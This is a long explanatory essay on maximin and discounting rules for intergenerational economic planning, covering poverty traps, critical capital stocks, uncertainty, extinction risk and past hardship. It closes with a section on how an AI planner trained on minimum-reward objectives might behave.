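The two rules that reliably combine growth with a stable plan give the poor first generation no extra protection. With f(k) = 4√k and β = 0.9, both cut that generation's consumption by more than a quarter, as Calvo's planner did. The rules instead protect later generations from decline.

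A required growth rate can do both where capital has a constant return. Under the rule that Llavador and colleagues propose, a planner who requires 1.9% growth in the economy with a return of 1.2 gives the first generation 0.181, and every later planner keeps to the plan. Mixed planners with a weight of 4.5 follow the same path by recalculating, but they expect faster growth that never comes. The planner still has to justify the required rate, as mixed planners have to justify their weight.

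## Whether the trap comes from the objective or from the economy

Pham and Pham's economy of wary households can collapse, and the cause could be either the households' concern for the minimum or the market they save in. Putting a maximin planner in charge of the same economy separates these two possible causes, because a planner chooses the next generation's capital directly, which the households cannot do.

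### How a planner differs from wary savers

Wary people consider only their own lives, while a maximin planner will not let later generations fall below a welfare level it could have guaranteed to everyone.

The planner can also draw on more of society's output than the market can. In the market, new capital comes only from the wages of the young. Consider the fully wary economy with A = 3.6, a = 0.3, ρ = −0.6 and n = 1.1, starting with 0.001 units of capital per worker. It produces about 0.025 per worker, of which 0.0011 must be invested to give the next, larger generation the same capital per worker. But the wage is only about 0.0009, so capital per worker falls even if the young save everything they earn. A planner could take the 0.0011 from the old, who receive the other 96% of output.

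Jones and Manuelli show in *Finite lifetimes and growth* that low incomes among the young also limit growth in richer economies. In overlapping-generations models with one sector and no increasing returns, growth eventually stops because the young cannot afford to buy a large capital stock. Redistributing income to them can make growth last, even if an income tax pays for it. The working-paper version contrasts this with models in which people live for ever and keep accumulating capital as long as the return is high enough.

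Households also have to guess the return on their savings. In Pham and Pham's example with three equilibria, a society with one unit of capital per worker collapses if the young expect a high return and save little. A planner sets next period's capital without forecasting any return, so expectations could not cause a collapse. From the same starting point, it could guarantee everyone consumption of about 1.00 in both youth and old age.

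### The same economy under a planner

Now start the economy with A = 3.6 at half a unit of capital per worker, which is just below the market's threshold. Output per worker is

f(0.5) = 3.6 × (0.3 × 0.5^(−0.6) + 0.7)^(−1/0.6) ≈ 2.833

Because the workforce grows by a tenth each generation, keeping capital per worker constant takes 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. That leaves 2.283 to consume. For each worker there are 1/1.1, or about 0.91, old people, so an equal division gives everyone 2.283/1.91, or about 1.20. The general formula is

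x(k) = (f(k) − nk) / (1 + 1/n)

| Capital per worker | Output | Cost of keeping capital constant | Left to consume | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.241 | 0.110 | 1.131 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.833 | 0.550 | 2.283 | 1.20 |
| 0.984 (golden rule) | 3.582 | 1.082 | 2.500 | 1.31 |
| 2.268 (market's upper steady state) | 4.425 | 2.495 | 1.930 | 1.01 |

The maximin planner keeps capital at 0.5 forever and gives everyone 1.20 in youth and in old age. It cannot guarantee more, because that would eventually exhaust the capital.

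In the market, capital falls to about 0.45 in the next generation and then towards zero. The people alive at the start do slightly better than under the planner because they live off capital. The old consume 1.23 and the first workers 1.22, but from the third generation of workers onwards everyone gets less than 1.20. Here the maximin planner makes the first generation consume less than it would have chosen to, whereas critics usually object that maximin requires too little sacrifice from that generation. If the planner had to let the first old people keep their 1.23, it could still guarantee everyone else about 1.19.

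A government could achieve nearly the same result without taking over investment. If it took about 2.6% of what the old receive from their savings and gave it to the wary young, they would save exactly enough to keep capital at 0.5. Without this small transfer, the economy would collapse completely. The balance is unstable because the tax only lowers the market's threshold to 0.5. With a slightly lower tax the economy would still collapse, and with a slightly higher one it would grow towards the upper steady state.

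The planner and the market differ more when capital starts at 0.1 units. In the market, the first old people consume 0.86 and the first young people 0.43, and capital falls by almost three-quarters in one generation. The planner keeps everyone's consumption at 0.59 in every generation.

That level is less than half of what the golden rule would provide, and the planner never raises it. Unwary savers with β = 1 would leave their descendants better off than the planner does. The first generation would consume only 0.23 when young and 1.09 when old, but later generations would approach 1.41 and 1.15. The maximin planner therefore avoids the collapse that occurs in a market of wary people, but also forgoes the growth that occurs when people are unwary.

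### Too much capital

A wary economy that escapes collapse ends up with 2.268 units of capital, more than twice the golden rule stock. People save 71% of their wages and get back only 41% of what they save. They consume 1.01 in each period of life, which is less than the planner provides with under a quarter as much capital.

Economists call this overaccumulation. Ray's *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* sets out the classic result that a path on which capital stays clearly above the golden rule in the long run is inefficient, meaning that another path from the same start would provide at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. Here, a planner could cut capital to 0.984 at once. Everyone alive would then consume 1.75 in that period, and everyone afterwards would consume 1.31.

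Wary households cannot make this change themselves, because saving is their only way to provide for old age. A planner can instead pay the old out of current output. At the golden rule, capital earns about 1.08 per worker for the old, and a transfer of 0.11 per worker from the young brings everyone to 1.31.

A planner who discounts the future normally avoids overaccumulation too. Ray proves that if a discounting planner's best path settles at one capital stock, that stock is no higher than the lowest golden rule stock, whatever the shape of the production function, so exceptions are possible only if the path never settles. Ray constructs such a case, in which returns to capital rise over some ranges and the planner alternates forever between two stocks above the golden rule. Consumption alternates between zero and at least 1.7, though society could have consumed more than 0.9 in every period.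 The example needs a utility function that rewards concentrating consumption in this way, because with ordinary diminishing marginal utility the best path always settles.

### Why a discounting planner may let a poor society decline

In Pham and Pham's economy, a discounting planner has no poverty trap. If β is 0.9 and the planner adds up the average welfare of each generation, capital moves from any starting point towards about 0.89 units, which is enough to give everyone almost 1.31.

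The planner escapes the trap because capital has diminishing returns, so it is most productive where it is scarcest. But some investments add little to output at first, as a railway may until it reaches a port. Economists represent this with a convex-concave production function, in which each extra unit of capital adds more output than the one before up to some point, and less after that.

Huang, Pouzo and Rodríguez-Clare (2025), in *Characterizing Optimality in Dynamic Settings*, offer a simple way to find where a planner might end up in such an economy. Suppose society is keeping its capital at k and considers saving one more unit. This costs one unit of consumption now and adds f′(k) units of output in the next period, which the planner discounts by β. They define a "locator function",

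L(k) = u′(f(k) − k) × (βf′(k) − 1)

which is positive where a little more saving is worthwhile and negative where it is not. An interior stock can be a long-run resting point only if L is zero there. Capital returns to such a point after a small disturbance if L slopes downwards, and moves away from it if L slopes upwards.

With a convex-concave production function, f′ rises and then falls, and the planner's patience determines which of three cases applies. If βf′(k) is above 1 even at the smallest stocks, a society with any capital grows to the same high level. If βf′(k) is below 1 everywhere, the planner runs capital down to nothing from every starting point. In between, L is zero at two stocks. The planner may still run capital down to nothing from every starting point. If not, the higher of the two stocks is stable, so a society that starts near it moves towards it, but a poorer one may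 decline to zero.

The function cannot show exactly where the society's long-run outcome changes, because it measures only the effects of small changes in saving. A planner in a poor society may find that one more unit of capital is not worth the saving it requires, even though a large investment would be. The planner then has to compare two complete plans, one that builds capital up and one that consumes it.

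In a simple example, society needs 10 units of capital to finish an irrigation system, which it can use only once it is complete. Until then, capital returns 5% per generation. Afterwards, output is 12 in every generation, which leaves 2 to consume after replacing the 10. The planner maximises the discounted sum of the logarithm of consumption, with a discount factor of β = 0.9. Saving at a return of 5% isn't worthwhile in itself, since 0.9 × 1.05 is below 1, so the only reason to save is to finish the system.

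The planner finishes it if society starts with more than about 7.88 units and otherwise consumes the capital. At 7.88 units the two plans are equally good by the planner's measure, although they are very different for the people who live through them.

| Plan from 7.88 units | 1st generation | 8th | 9th | 20th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consume the capital | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0 |
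| Finish the project | 0.20 | 0.14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximin planner | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Economists often call such a starting point a Skiba point. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2019), in *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model*, call it the critical capital stock. They credit Skiba with suggesting in 1978 that it exists. They credit the proof, which covers a range of discount rates, to *A complete characterization of optimal growth paths in an aggregated model* (Dechert and Nishimura, 1983). Colin Clark's 1971 work on renewable resources may be the earliest analysis of the idea.

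The planner controls all investment and foresees everything, yet it still lets the poor society decline because the reward for saving is too distant. This happens with no market and no wary agents. Greater patience lowers the threshold. In the irrigation example, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers it from 7.88 to about 3.35 units, and once β exceeds about 0.952, the planner builds up capital from any starting point. If β is below about 0.66, the planner abandons the irrigation system even where it already exists.

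Akao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for convex-concave production in general. The critical stock is zero when the discount rate equals the return on the first unit of capital. It rises with the discount rate until it meets the high steady state and disappears. At higher discount rates, the best plan is to run capital down from any stock. In their numerical example, the first unit of capital returns 0.1% per unit of time, the return on an extra unit peaks at 16.3%, and total output per unit of capital peaks at 12.6%. A critical stock exists for any discount rate above 0.1% and up to 12.6%.

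At discount rates above 12.6%, whether the planner keeps the high steady state depends on how willing it is to accept uneven consumption. The parameter η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. With η = 0.7, the planner keeps the high steady state until the discount rate reaches 16.3%, but with η = 0.3 it gives up at a lower rate. Running capital down brings a period of high consumption followed by a long decline, and a planner with a higher η is less willing to accept that because it has a stronger preference for even consumption.

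### What the maximin planner does at the threshold

At the critical stock, the maximin planner rejects both of the discounting planner's plans because one sacrifices the first generations and the other sacrifices the last. In the irrigation example, the maximin planner keeps the 7.88 units of capital and gives every generation 0.39. The plan that consumes the capital provides more at first but leaves every generation from the fifteenth onwards worse off than under maximin.

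Whether maximin compares well therefore depends on what the discounting planner would do instead. Below the critical stock, the discounting planner would let society decline to nothing, and maximin prevents this. Above it, the discounting planner would make later generations rich. Suppose the irrigation society starts with 9.9 units. The first generation could complete the project by consuming 0.395 instead of 0.495, and every later generation would then have 2. The maximin planner would not do this, even though only one generation would sacrifice and all later ones would be four times as well off.

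A society can lose much more consumption through this refusal when returns rise than when they diminish, because a small stock produces so little. With 0.1 units of capital, the society in Akao and colleagues' example can sustain consumption of only 0.0026, and a maximin planner would keep it there. A planner with a discount rate of 1% would build capital up until consumption was about ninety times as high, because 0.1 is well above the critical stock at that rate, which is at most 0.036.

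One of the economies that Huang and colleagues simulate shows the opposite case, in which the discounting planner does the most damage. Its production function is

f(k) = −0.0887k³ + 0.5k² + 0.5k

and the planner's discount factor is 0.7. They find that capital goes to zero from every starting point. Yet a society with about 3.17 units, the golden rule stock, could consume 0.61 for ever, and a maximin planner would make sure that it did. With 2 units, the maximin planner would hold consumption at 0.29, while the discounting planner would again run capital down to nothing.

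When capital is below about 1.30 units, a planner with either objective is trapped, because output is less than the capital that produced it and the stock shrinks even if nobody consumes anything. The highest level any planner can guarantee is therefore zero, so maximin ranks all feasible futures equally.

### Which traps a planner removes

A planner removes the traps that arise because the young fund all investment, because savers' expectations are self-fulfilling, or because people can provide for old age only by accumulating capital. Concern for the minimum contributes to the wary economy's collapse only through these market features. An economy with the same technology and starting capital does not collapse under a maximin planner, so Pham and Pham's results are not evidence that it would.

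Other market traps may partly remain under a planner. Huang and colleagues study an economy in which workers in one industry are more productive when more people worked in it in the previous period. In a market, firms may ignore how their workers' experience benefits others, and earlier economists showed that a country can get stuck with the wrong industries as a result. A planner who discounts the future takes this benefit into account. But if learning is strong enough, the best long-run outcome may still depend on where the economy starts, because the losses from building up an industry from nothing can outweigh the gains for that planner.

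Stagnation, by contrast, comes from the maximin objective itself. In the wary economy, a planner with β = 0.9 could have more than doubled consumption in the society with 0.1 units of capital, using the same resources and powers. Better coordination would not change the maximin planner's choice, because the only thing that stops it from investing is that the first generation would have to consume less.

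However, maximin does not always hold welfare constant, and Cairns and Tian (2010) warn against assuming that it does. In *Sustained development of a society with a renewable resource*, they study a society whose population depends on a resource that grows back, such as a forest. From some starting points, the best maximin path has a middle stretch in which welfare can rise above the guaranteed minimum.

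Whether a discounting planner lets society decline depends on both technology and patience. Decline happens only if returns at small capital stocks are too low to satisfy the planner, and a more patient planner lets society decline from a smaller range of stocks. Patience makes no difference where capital cannot replace itself, as below 1.30 units in the simulated economy. A society there could escape only through better technology or capital from outside.

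## Extinction risk, uncertain technology and past hardship

The planners compared so far know what capital will produce in every future generation and that another generation will always follow, but a real planner knows neither. Uncertainty also makes maximin ambiguous, because which generation ends up worst off may depend on luck.

### Lowest expectation or expected lowest

Suppose each generation has a welfare of 10, or of 1 with an independent chance of 10%. One planner works out what each generation can expect and then looks for the lowest figure. Every generation expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so the lowest expectation is 9.1 however long history lasts. Another planner finds the worst-off generation in each possible history and then averages over histories. The minimum is 10 only if all n generations are lucky, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ, so the expected minimum is

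1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ

This comes to about 4.1 over ten generations and 1.0002 over a hundred.

The first method is called ex ante and the second ex post. In *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Mongin and Pivato use this distinction to extend maximin to cases where society does not know what each person will receive. Rawls favoured an ex ante version of the difference principle, according to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*.

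Over a long history the choice between them matters enormously. The table compares four policies for a hundred generations.

| Policy | Lowest expectation | Expected lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation gets 10, with a 10% chance of 1 | 9.1 | 1.00 |
| Each gets 10, with a 5% chance of 1 | 9.55 | 1.05 |
| Each gets 2, with a 10% chance of 1.1 | 1.91 | 1.10 |
| One draw for everybody: a 90% chance that all get 1, otherwise all get 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

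At least one of a hundred generations will almost certainly fall into the bad state, so the expected minimum depends almost entirely on how bad that state is. Halving the risk raises the expected minimum less than lifting the worst level from 1 to 1.1 does, even if the good level has to fall from 10 to 2. The last policy is the most troubling because it has the highest expected minimum even though it leaves ninety generations at 1 on average, compared with ten under the first policy. Its expected minimum is highest because the bad outcomes all occur in the same histories.

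Maximising the lowest expected welfare avoids these results but has its own fault. Suppose a lottery gives one generation in ten a welfare of 1 and the others 10. Each generation's expected welfare before the draw is 9.1, so an ex ante planner prefers the lottery to a certain 9 for everyone, even though some generation is sure to end up at 1. A person who cares about the worst-off because of how their lives actually go will find that hard to accept.

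### Saving when technology is uncertain

Calvo (1977), in *Optimal Maximin Accumulation with Uncertain Future Technology*, defined maximin for risky situations and applied it to economic growth. Calvo found that the planner saves at least as much when technology is uncertain as when it is certain.

A two-generation example suggests why. The first generation divides 12 units between its own consumption and saving, and the second consumes whatever the savings produce. Each unit saved yields either 3 units or 1, with equal probability, and welfare is the logarithm of consumption.

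| Planner | Saving | First generation consumes | Second, if lucky | Second, if unlucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the return will be 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Maximises the lowest expectation | 4.39 | 7.61 | 13.18 | 4.39 |
| Maximises the expected lowest | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The second generation's prospects are worse under a risky return than under a certain return of 2, so the ex ante planner saves more to compensate. The ex post planner saves more still, to protect the second generation if it is unlucky. But this extra saving depends on how the planner measures welfare. If welfare equals consumption and the return is either 3.5 or 0.5, the ex post planner saves only 2.67, because each unit saved takes 1 from the first generation and gives an unlucky second generation only 0.5.

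None of this lifts a poor society out of poverty. Ha-Huy and Nguyen describe Calvo's result as pessimistic because an economy with little capital still stays that way forever. Under certainty, the planner of a poor society saves just enough to maintain its capital, so a planner who saves "at least as much" under uncertainty may save only that amount.

A planner could also ignore probabilities and maximise the lowest welfare of any generation in any possible state. This can require the first generation to give up far more than it would for growth. Suppose each unit saved almost certainly returns 3 units to the second generation, with one chance in a million that it returns only 0.1. If the return were certain to be 3, both generations would consume 9. The worst-case planner instead saves 10.9 of the 12 units and leaves the first generation with 1.09, which is what the second would get if the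 return were 0.1.

*Fair Intergenerational Utilitarianism* (Piacquadio, 2014) offers a way to avoid such extremes. Because people must save before they know which technology they will have, no saving policy can equalise consumption between lucky and unlucky states. Piacquadio therefore measures each generation's consumption as a ratio to a fair benchmark for the state it lives in. The benchmark wastes nothing and gives each generation consumption that is as good, in society's view, as the risky consumption of later generations. As the planner's aversion to risk and aversion to inequality between generations both rise without limit, the rule becomes maximin, which maximises the lowest of these ratios.

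If society judges risks by expected log consumption, the benchmark in the million-to-one case gives the first generation almost exactly 9 and the second either 9 or 0.3. A generation has a smaller claim on resources if helping it would take a lot of them. This plan is more sensible, but it gives up the guarantee that attracts many people to maximin, since the unlucky generation gets less than a third of what the worst-case planner would secure for it.

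### A fixed chance of extinction

Llavador and colleagues study uncertainty about whether later generations will exist at all. Humanity has the same chance p of dying out after each generation, whatever the planner does. History therefore lasts exactly T generations with probability p(1 − p)^{T−1}. The planner values each possible history by its worst-off generation and maximises the expected value:

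p u_1 + p(1 − p) min{u_1, u_2} + p(1 − p)² min{u_1, u_2, u_3} + …

This is an expected minimum, but the calculation leaves out the people who would have lived after extinction rather than counting them as badly off.

If the planner instead adds up the welfare of everyone who lives, the expected total is

u_1 + (1 − p)u_2 + (1 − p)²u_3 + …

which is a discounted sum with a factor φ = 1 − p. Llavador and colleagues consider this the most solid justification for discounting. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, defend the same rule as "extinction discounting". Later generations get less weight only because they are less likely to exist, and everyone who does exist counts equally.

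The two planners behave identically when society can only share out a fixed stock of some good. Neither lets consumption rise over time. If a later generation consumed more than an earlier one, the utilitarian planner could swap the two amounts, putting the larger one where it is more likely to be used. The maximin planner could take a little from the richer, later generation and give it to those before it, raising the minimum in every history that ends before the later generation arrives. If welfare never rises, the worst-off generation in any history is the last one. Each minimum in the first formula is then the latest u, and the formula becomes p times the discounted sum.

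The shared plan can be harsh on later generations. With a stock of 100 units, an extinction risk of 10% per generation and welfare of ln(1 + y), where y is consumption, the first generation gets about 12.5 units and the twenty-fifth gets 0.07. Everyone after that gets nothing, although there is a 7% chance that a twenty-sixth generation will exist. Without extinction risk, maximin would not single out a plan, because a fixed stock cannot give infinitely many generations a positive minimum.

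In an economy with production, a moderate risk of extinction may not change the planner's choice. Suppose society has 100,000 units of capital, which yield 105,000 units of output, so every generation can consume 5,000. If the first generation consumes one extra unit, each later generation must consume 0.05 units less. The minimum then rises by one unit if humanity dies out straight after the first generation, and otherwise falls by 0.05. With a 1% extinction risk, the expected gain is 0.01 and the expected loss is about 0.05, so the planner keeps consumption constant. With a 10% risk, the expected gain is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.045, so the planner lets the first generation consume more.

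In this example, the maximin planner loses its most attractive feature when the risk exceeds about 4.8%, the level at which φ × 1.05 = 1. With a 10% risk and logarithmic welfare, it lets consumption shrink towards zero, on the same path as a discounting planner with β = 0.9.

Llavador and colleagues prove a similar result for their education economy, with ξ, the rate at which teaching multiplies skill, in place of 1.05. If φξ is at least 1, the planner can ignore the risk and hold welfare at the highest level that could last forever. They prove this for societies that start with skill and capital in the right proportion, and conjecture that it holds for others. With their estimate of 20 for ξ, the risk would have to exceed 95% per generation before it mattered. This threshold depends heavily on the estimate, and it is much lower in the simple economy with a return of 5%.

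If φξ is below 1, welfare may decline. If there is enough capital relative to skill at the start, the maximin and utilitarian planners again choose the same declining path. If there is less, their paths can differ. In one worked example, the maximin planner gives the first generation more than the utilitarian planner does, and every later generation is about 1.5% worse off than under the utilitarian plan.

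But the extinction risk never makes this maximin planner choose growth. If the second generation were better off than the first, the planner could raise the minimum by shifting some resources back to the first. With a fixed extinction risk, a poor society therefore stays at its starting level or becomes poorer.

### When the planner can affect survival

Klaus Nehring, Andreu Mas-Colell and Geir Asheim objected that maximin prefers a shorter history to a longer one whose last generation is slightly worse off. Suppose four generations live at a welfare of 10 and humanity then dies out. In a second history, a fifth generation lives at 9. The first four generations are no worse off and the fifth has a good life, but the minimum falls from 10 to 9, so maximin ranks the second history lower.

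Llavador and colleagues reply that the difficulty is not critical in their model, because their planner cannot choose how long history lasts. It can only decide what a fifth generation would have if it existed, and giving that generation 9 is better than giving it nothing. They accept that the problem would become serious if the planner could influence the risk of extinction, and mention climate policy as a case where it might. Chichilnisky and colleagues also treat extinction as something people may partly influence.

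Maximin would then give the planner no reason to protect humanity's survival and sometimes a reason to end it. In the economy with f(k) = 4√k and one unit of capital, the planner can guarantee each generation at most 3 units of consumption if history continues. If history ends after the first generation, that generation can consume all 4 units, because nobody later needs the capital. A planner free to choose would therefore end history after the first generation.

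Maximin does the same with less drastic choices. Suppose every generation has a welfare of 10 and a 10% risk of extinction, and society could halve the risk by accepting a welfare of 9. The expected number of generations would double from 10 to 20, and expected total welfare would rise from 100 to 180. Maximin rejects the exchange because the minimum falls by 1, and it would do so even if the fall were 0.01. *Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon* (2016) contains a related result from a model where the planner chooses the size of each generation. When the planner can also choose how long history lasts, the maximin optimum in one scenario is only 16 periods.

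Nehring suggested multiplying the minimum by the number of generations, T:

T × min{u_1, …, u_T}

Five generations with a minimum of 9 now score 45, and four at 10 score 40. The planner accepts a fifth generation if its welfare is above 8. This doesn't change the earlier result in the education economy, and a planner with φξ of at least 1 can still ignore a fixed risk.

The correction weakens as history gets longer. After a hundred generations at 10, one more generation must have a welfare level just over 9.9, or the product falls. At 9.8, the planner would prefer extinction unless there would be at least three more generations at that level. This happens because one generation's lower welfare reduces the value the formula assigns to every generation, including those whose lives have not changed.

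As Llavador and colleagues acknowledge, Nehring's rule also leads to Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Ten generations with a welfare of 10 score 100 under the rule, but 1,001 generations with a welfare of 0.1 score 100.1. A planner that could prolong history by making everyone poorer might have to do so until life was hardly worth living.

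*Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) generalises the correction by multiplying a positive minimum by a weight that starts at 1 and never falls as the population grows. A negative minimum is left unchanged. Nehring's rule uses the number of generations as the weight, but the weight could also level off. Suppose it is 2 − 1/T for T generations, which is always below 2. Ten generations at welfare 10 then score 19, and no history with a minimum below 9.5 can score higher, however long it lasts.

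A weight that levels off brings back part of the original problem. Under the same formula, a hundred generations at 10 score 19.9, while a thousand at 9.9 score about 19.8, so the planner turns down nine hundred more generations of very good lives to avoid a 1% drop in minimum welfare. Every choice of weight has at least one of two results. If the weight grows without limit, enough generations at any positive level can outscore any shorter history. If it does not, ending a long enough history scores higher than continuing it at a slightly lower level.

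The critical-level version of leximin errs in the other direction. *Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) compares populations of different sizes using a critical level, the welfare level at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If that level is 2, the rule compares ten generations at 10 with eleven at 2.1 by adding an imaginary generation at 2 to the shorter history. The shorter history's lowest level is then 2, which is below 2.1, so the rule ranks the longer history higher. Zuber considers this a serious drawback, and it is at least as hard to defend as the preference for a shorter history.

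### Generations that have already lived

A planner that maximises minimum welfare over all of time has to include past generations. Suppose an earlier generation had a welfare level of 1, and every available future would give everyone between 2 and 10. The minimum over history is 1 whichever future the planner chooses, so it is indifferent between giving everyone 2 and giving everyone 10. Past hardship this severe would leave the planner with no guidance on most of its decisions.

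Uncertainty makes such ties more likely. In the example where each generation has a 10% chance of a welfare of 1, the first unlucky generation permanently sets the minimum at 1. A planner who still counts that generation after its death has no reason to reduce the risk for anyone else. Under Nehring's correction, only T can still change, so the planner would want as many generations as possible but would not care whether they lived at 1 or at 10.

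The argument for stagnation also depends on ignoring past generations. Suppose that in the square-root economy, where the maximin planner held consumption at 1.9, earlier generations had consumed only 1. Seventeen generations could then consume 1 while capital grew to the golden rule stock, without lowering the minimum over history. Maximin would rank this plan equal to stagnation, but it would also rank both equal to a plan that let consumption fall from 1.9 to 1 and kept it there.

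One remedy is to count only present and future people. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, support something close to this with a principle they call independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this principle, if someone's life is over and was the same under either choice, how good it was should not affect which choice is better. Maximin over all of history violates this principle. The planner is indifferent between a future at 10 and one at 2 because a past generation lived at 1. If that generation had lived at 20, the planner would prefer the future at 10.

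Counting only present and future people does not remove every tie, because some people now alive may already have suffered badly. Suppose an old person's lifetime welfare will be 1 whatever the planner does. Until that person dies, the planner is indifferent between all futures in which nobody else falls below 1. Afterwards, it ranks those futures differently, though nothing about them has changed. Ignoring living people's past hardship would prevent this, but it would also remove a reason to help those whose lives have gone worst.

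Leximin handles the problem better because it breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. If a past generation is at 1 whatever the planner does, leximin prefers a future at 10 to a future at 2. The same reasoning applies to the old person. Blackorby and colleagues derive critical-level leximin from Hammond equity and independence of the utilities of the dead, so a planner can satisfy the independence principle without removing anyone from the comparison.

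But both remedies bring back stagnation in the square-root economy. Once the generation at 1 no longer determines the result, the worst-off people whose welfare the planner can still change are those who would have to save, so the planner keeps their consumption at 1.9.

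## What changes when the planner is an AI system

The stagnation theorem depends only on an objective and a production function, so it would apply to an AI system that maximised minimum welfare just as it applies to a government. The collapse of wary economies applies less directly, because it depends on how households save in a market. Both conclusions are inferences from economic theory. Nobody appears to have built a system that maximises the minimum welfare across generations, though researchers have built some that maximise or measure other minimums.

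The closest match in mathematical form comes from robotics. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses a standard method that gives each state s of a robot a safety margin h(s), where a negative margin means failure. The value of a state is the highest minimum margin that any policy can maintain from there on:

V(s) = sup inf h(s_t)

This formula is maximin over time, with a safety margin in place of welfare, so it also ranks staying put above a temporary loss that leads to a gain. Suppose a robot has a margin of 2 and could reach a position with a margin of 5, but only by passing through one with a margin of 1. The formula assigns a value of 2 to staying put and 1 to moving. This hardly matters for safety, because the margin stays above zero either way. A welfare planner with a fixed floor below today's level would also have room to invest, but it would need another goal to give it a reason to.

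Other systems use a minimum across individuals. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) measures the fairness of a society of software agents partly by the experience of its worst-off member. Work on climate policy covers longer periods but uses different objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system called JUSTICE, in which the regions of the world share a reward for low global temperature and high economic output, with no term for the worst-off generation.

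Someone could also give an AI system the objective in ordinary language. "Make the worst-off generation as well off as possible" does not specify how to treat risk or whether past generations count, so the system would have to decide both. It might also optimise only roughly. In the square-root economy, a planner that ignored differences of half a percent would no longer rule out growth, which can begin with a sacrifice of that size, but it would have no reason to prefer growth either.

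### Training a system on the lowest reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward after each one and learns to maximise the total reward. The total is the wrong target for maximin, because it can rise while the minimum falls. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes the same mismatch for robots that must avoid failure, an objective it calls "fundamentally non-additive".

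Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by giving the agent a memory. Alongside the state of the world, the agent carries h, the lowest reward it has received so far. It gets the first reward in full. After that, a new reward r counts only if it sets a new low:

adapted reward = min(0, r − h)

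Rewards of 5, 4, 9 and 3 become 5, −1, 0 and −1, which add up to 3, the minimum of the original sequence. Standard learning algorithms can then maximise the total.

The memory matters because the best action can depend on earlier rewards. Suppose the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent must then choose between a certain −1 and a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble gives an expected minimum of 0.7, while the safe option gives −1. After a first reward of −1, the safe option is better because the minimum cannot rise above −1 and the gamble could lower it. An agent without a record of the first reward cannot tell these cases apart. Nägele and colleagues use a similar two-step problem and find that earlier methods, which lack this memory, fail to solve it.

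In one experiment, an agent learned to land a simulated spacecraft in gusty wind while being penalised for its highest speed at any moment. It balanced a low top speed against a good landing better than an agent penalised for its speed at every step. This shows that learning from the worst moment is practical in a small simulated task, which is far from a test of economic planning.

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the rule that combines rewards, without changing the state. When the rule takes the minimum, the value of a situation is the lower of the present reward and the value of what follows. They tested rules of this kind, including maximums and risk-adjusted returns, on control tasks and investment portfolios.

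For a planner, the two methods differ in how they treat the past. Tang and colleagues' rule counts only future rewards. An agent that instead tracks the lowest reward in history would run into the problem of past hardship, because no improvement above an earlier low would earn it anything. A developer could avoid this by starting the agent's record in the present.

Training also has to account for how long the future lasts. Nägele and colleagues present their method for episodes of finite length. Suppose a developer trained a maximin planner on ten-generation episodes of the square-root economy, where it could sustain consumption of 1.9 for ever. The simulation has no one after the tenth generation, so the best plan uses up all the capital by then and gives every generation about 1.901. The eighth generation leaves about 0.75 units of capital, the ninth about 0.52 and the tenth nothing. If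 the planner followed this plan in a society that continued, it would raise the ten generations' consumption by less than 0.1% and cause a complete collapse after them.

Discounting, the usual way to handle an endless future, creates a different problem. Tang and colleagues define a discounted minimum, which multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ before comparing them. If rewards are positive and γ is 0.9, the planner treats later generations as worse off than they are and compensates by making welfare grow by 11% per generation. In the economy where output is 1.2 times capital and the reward is consumption, discounting cuts the first generation's consumption from 0.2 to 0.089, which is less than the 0.12 it would get from a planner maximising the discounted sum of log consumption. If the reward were log consumption instead, it would be negative at these levels, and the planner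 would treat later hardship as less serious than it is. Discounting, which developers often adopt for convenience, could therefore lead a planner that would otherwise impose no sacrifice to impose a large one, or to let welfare decline.

### Why experiments look like investment

An AI planner would not know the production function in advance. It would have to learn which policies work while people live under them.

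Suppose current practice gives each generation a welfare of 5. A new practice will give either 1 or 8, with equal probability, and only a trial can show which. The generation that tries it has an expected welfare of 4.5. Later generations can adopt it if it works and keep the old practice if it doesn't, so their expected welfare is 6.5. A maximin planner refuses the trial, even if a thousand later generations could benefit, because the lowest expected welfare of any generation would fall from 5 to 4.5. The expected minimum would also fall to 4.5, since the minimum is 1 if the trial fails and 8 if it succeeds. The trial generation would give up expected welfare to provide later generations with knowledge, as it would give up welfare to provide them with capital, and the planner rejects both sacrifices for the same reason. It would accept a trial with better odds, such as an even chance of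 3 or 8, because the trial generation could then expect to gain.

Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, study a version of this problem in which every round affects a different person. Their example is a government programme that installs solar panels in one household after another without knowing which of several technologies is best. They score the programme with a power mean of the households' expected rewards:

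W_p = ((1/T) Σ u_tᵖ)^{1/p}

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average over T households. As p falls, badly served households count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity only the worst-off household counts.

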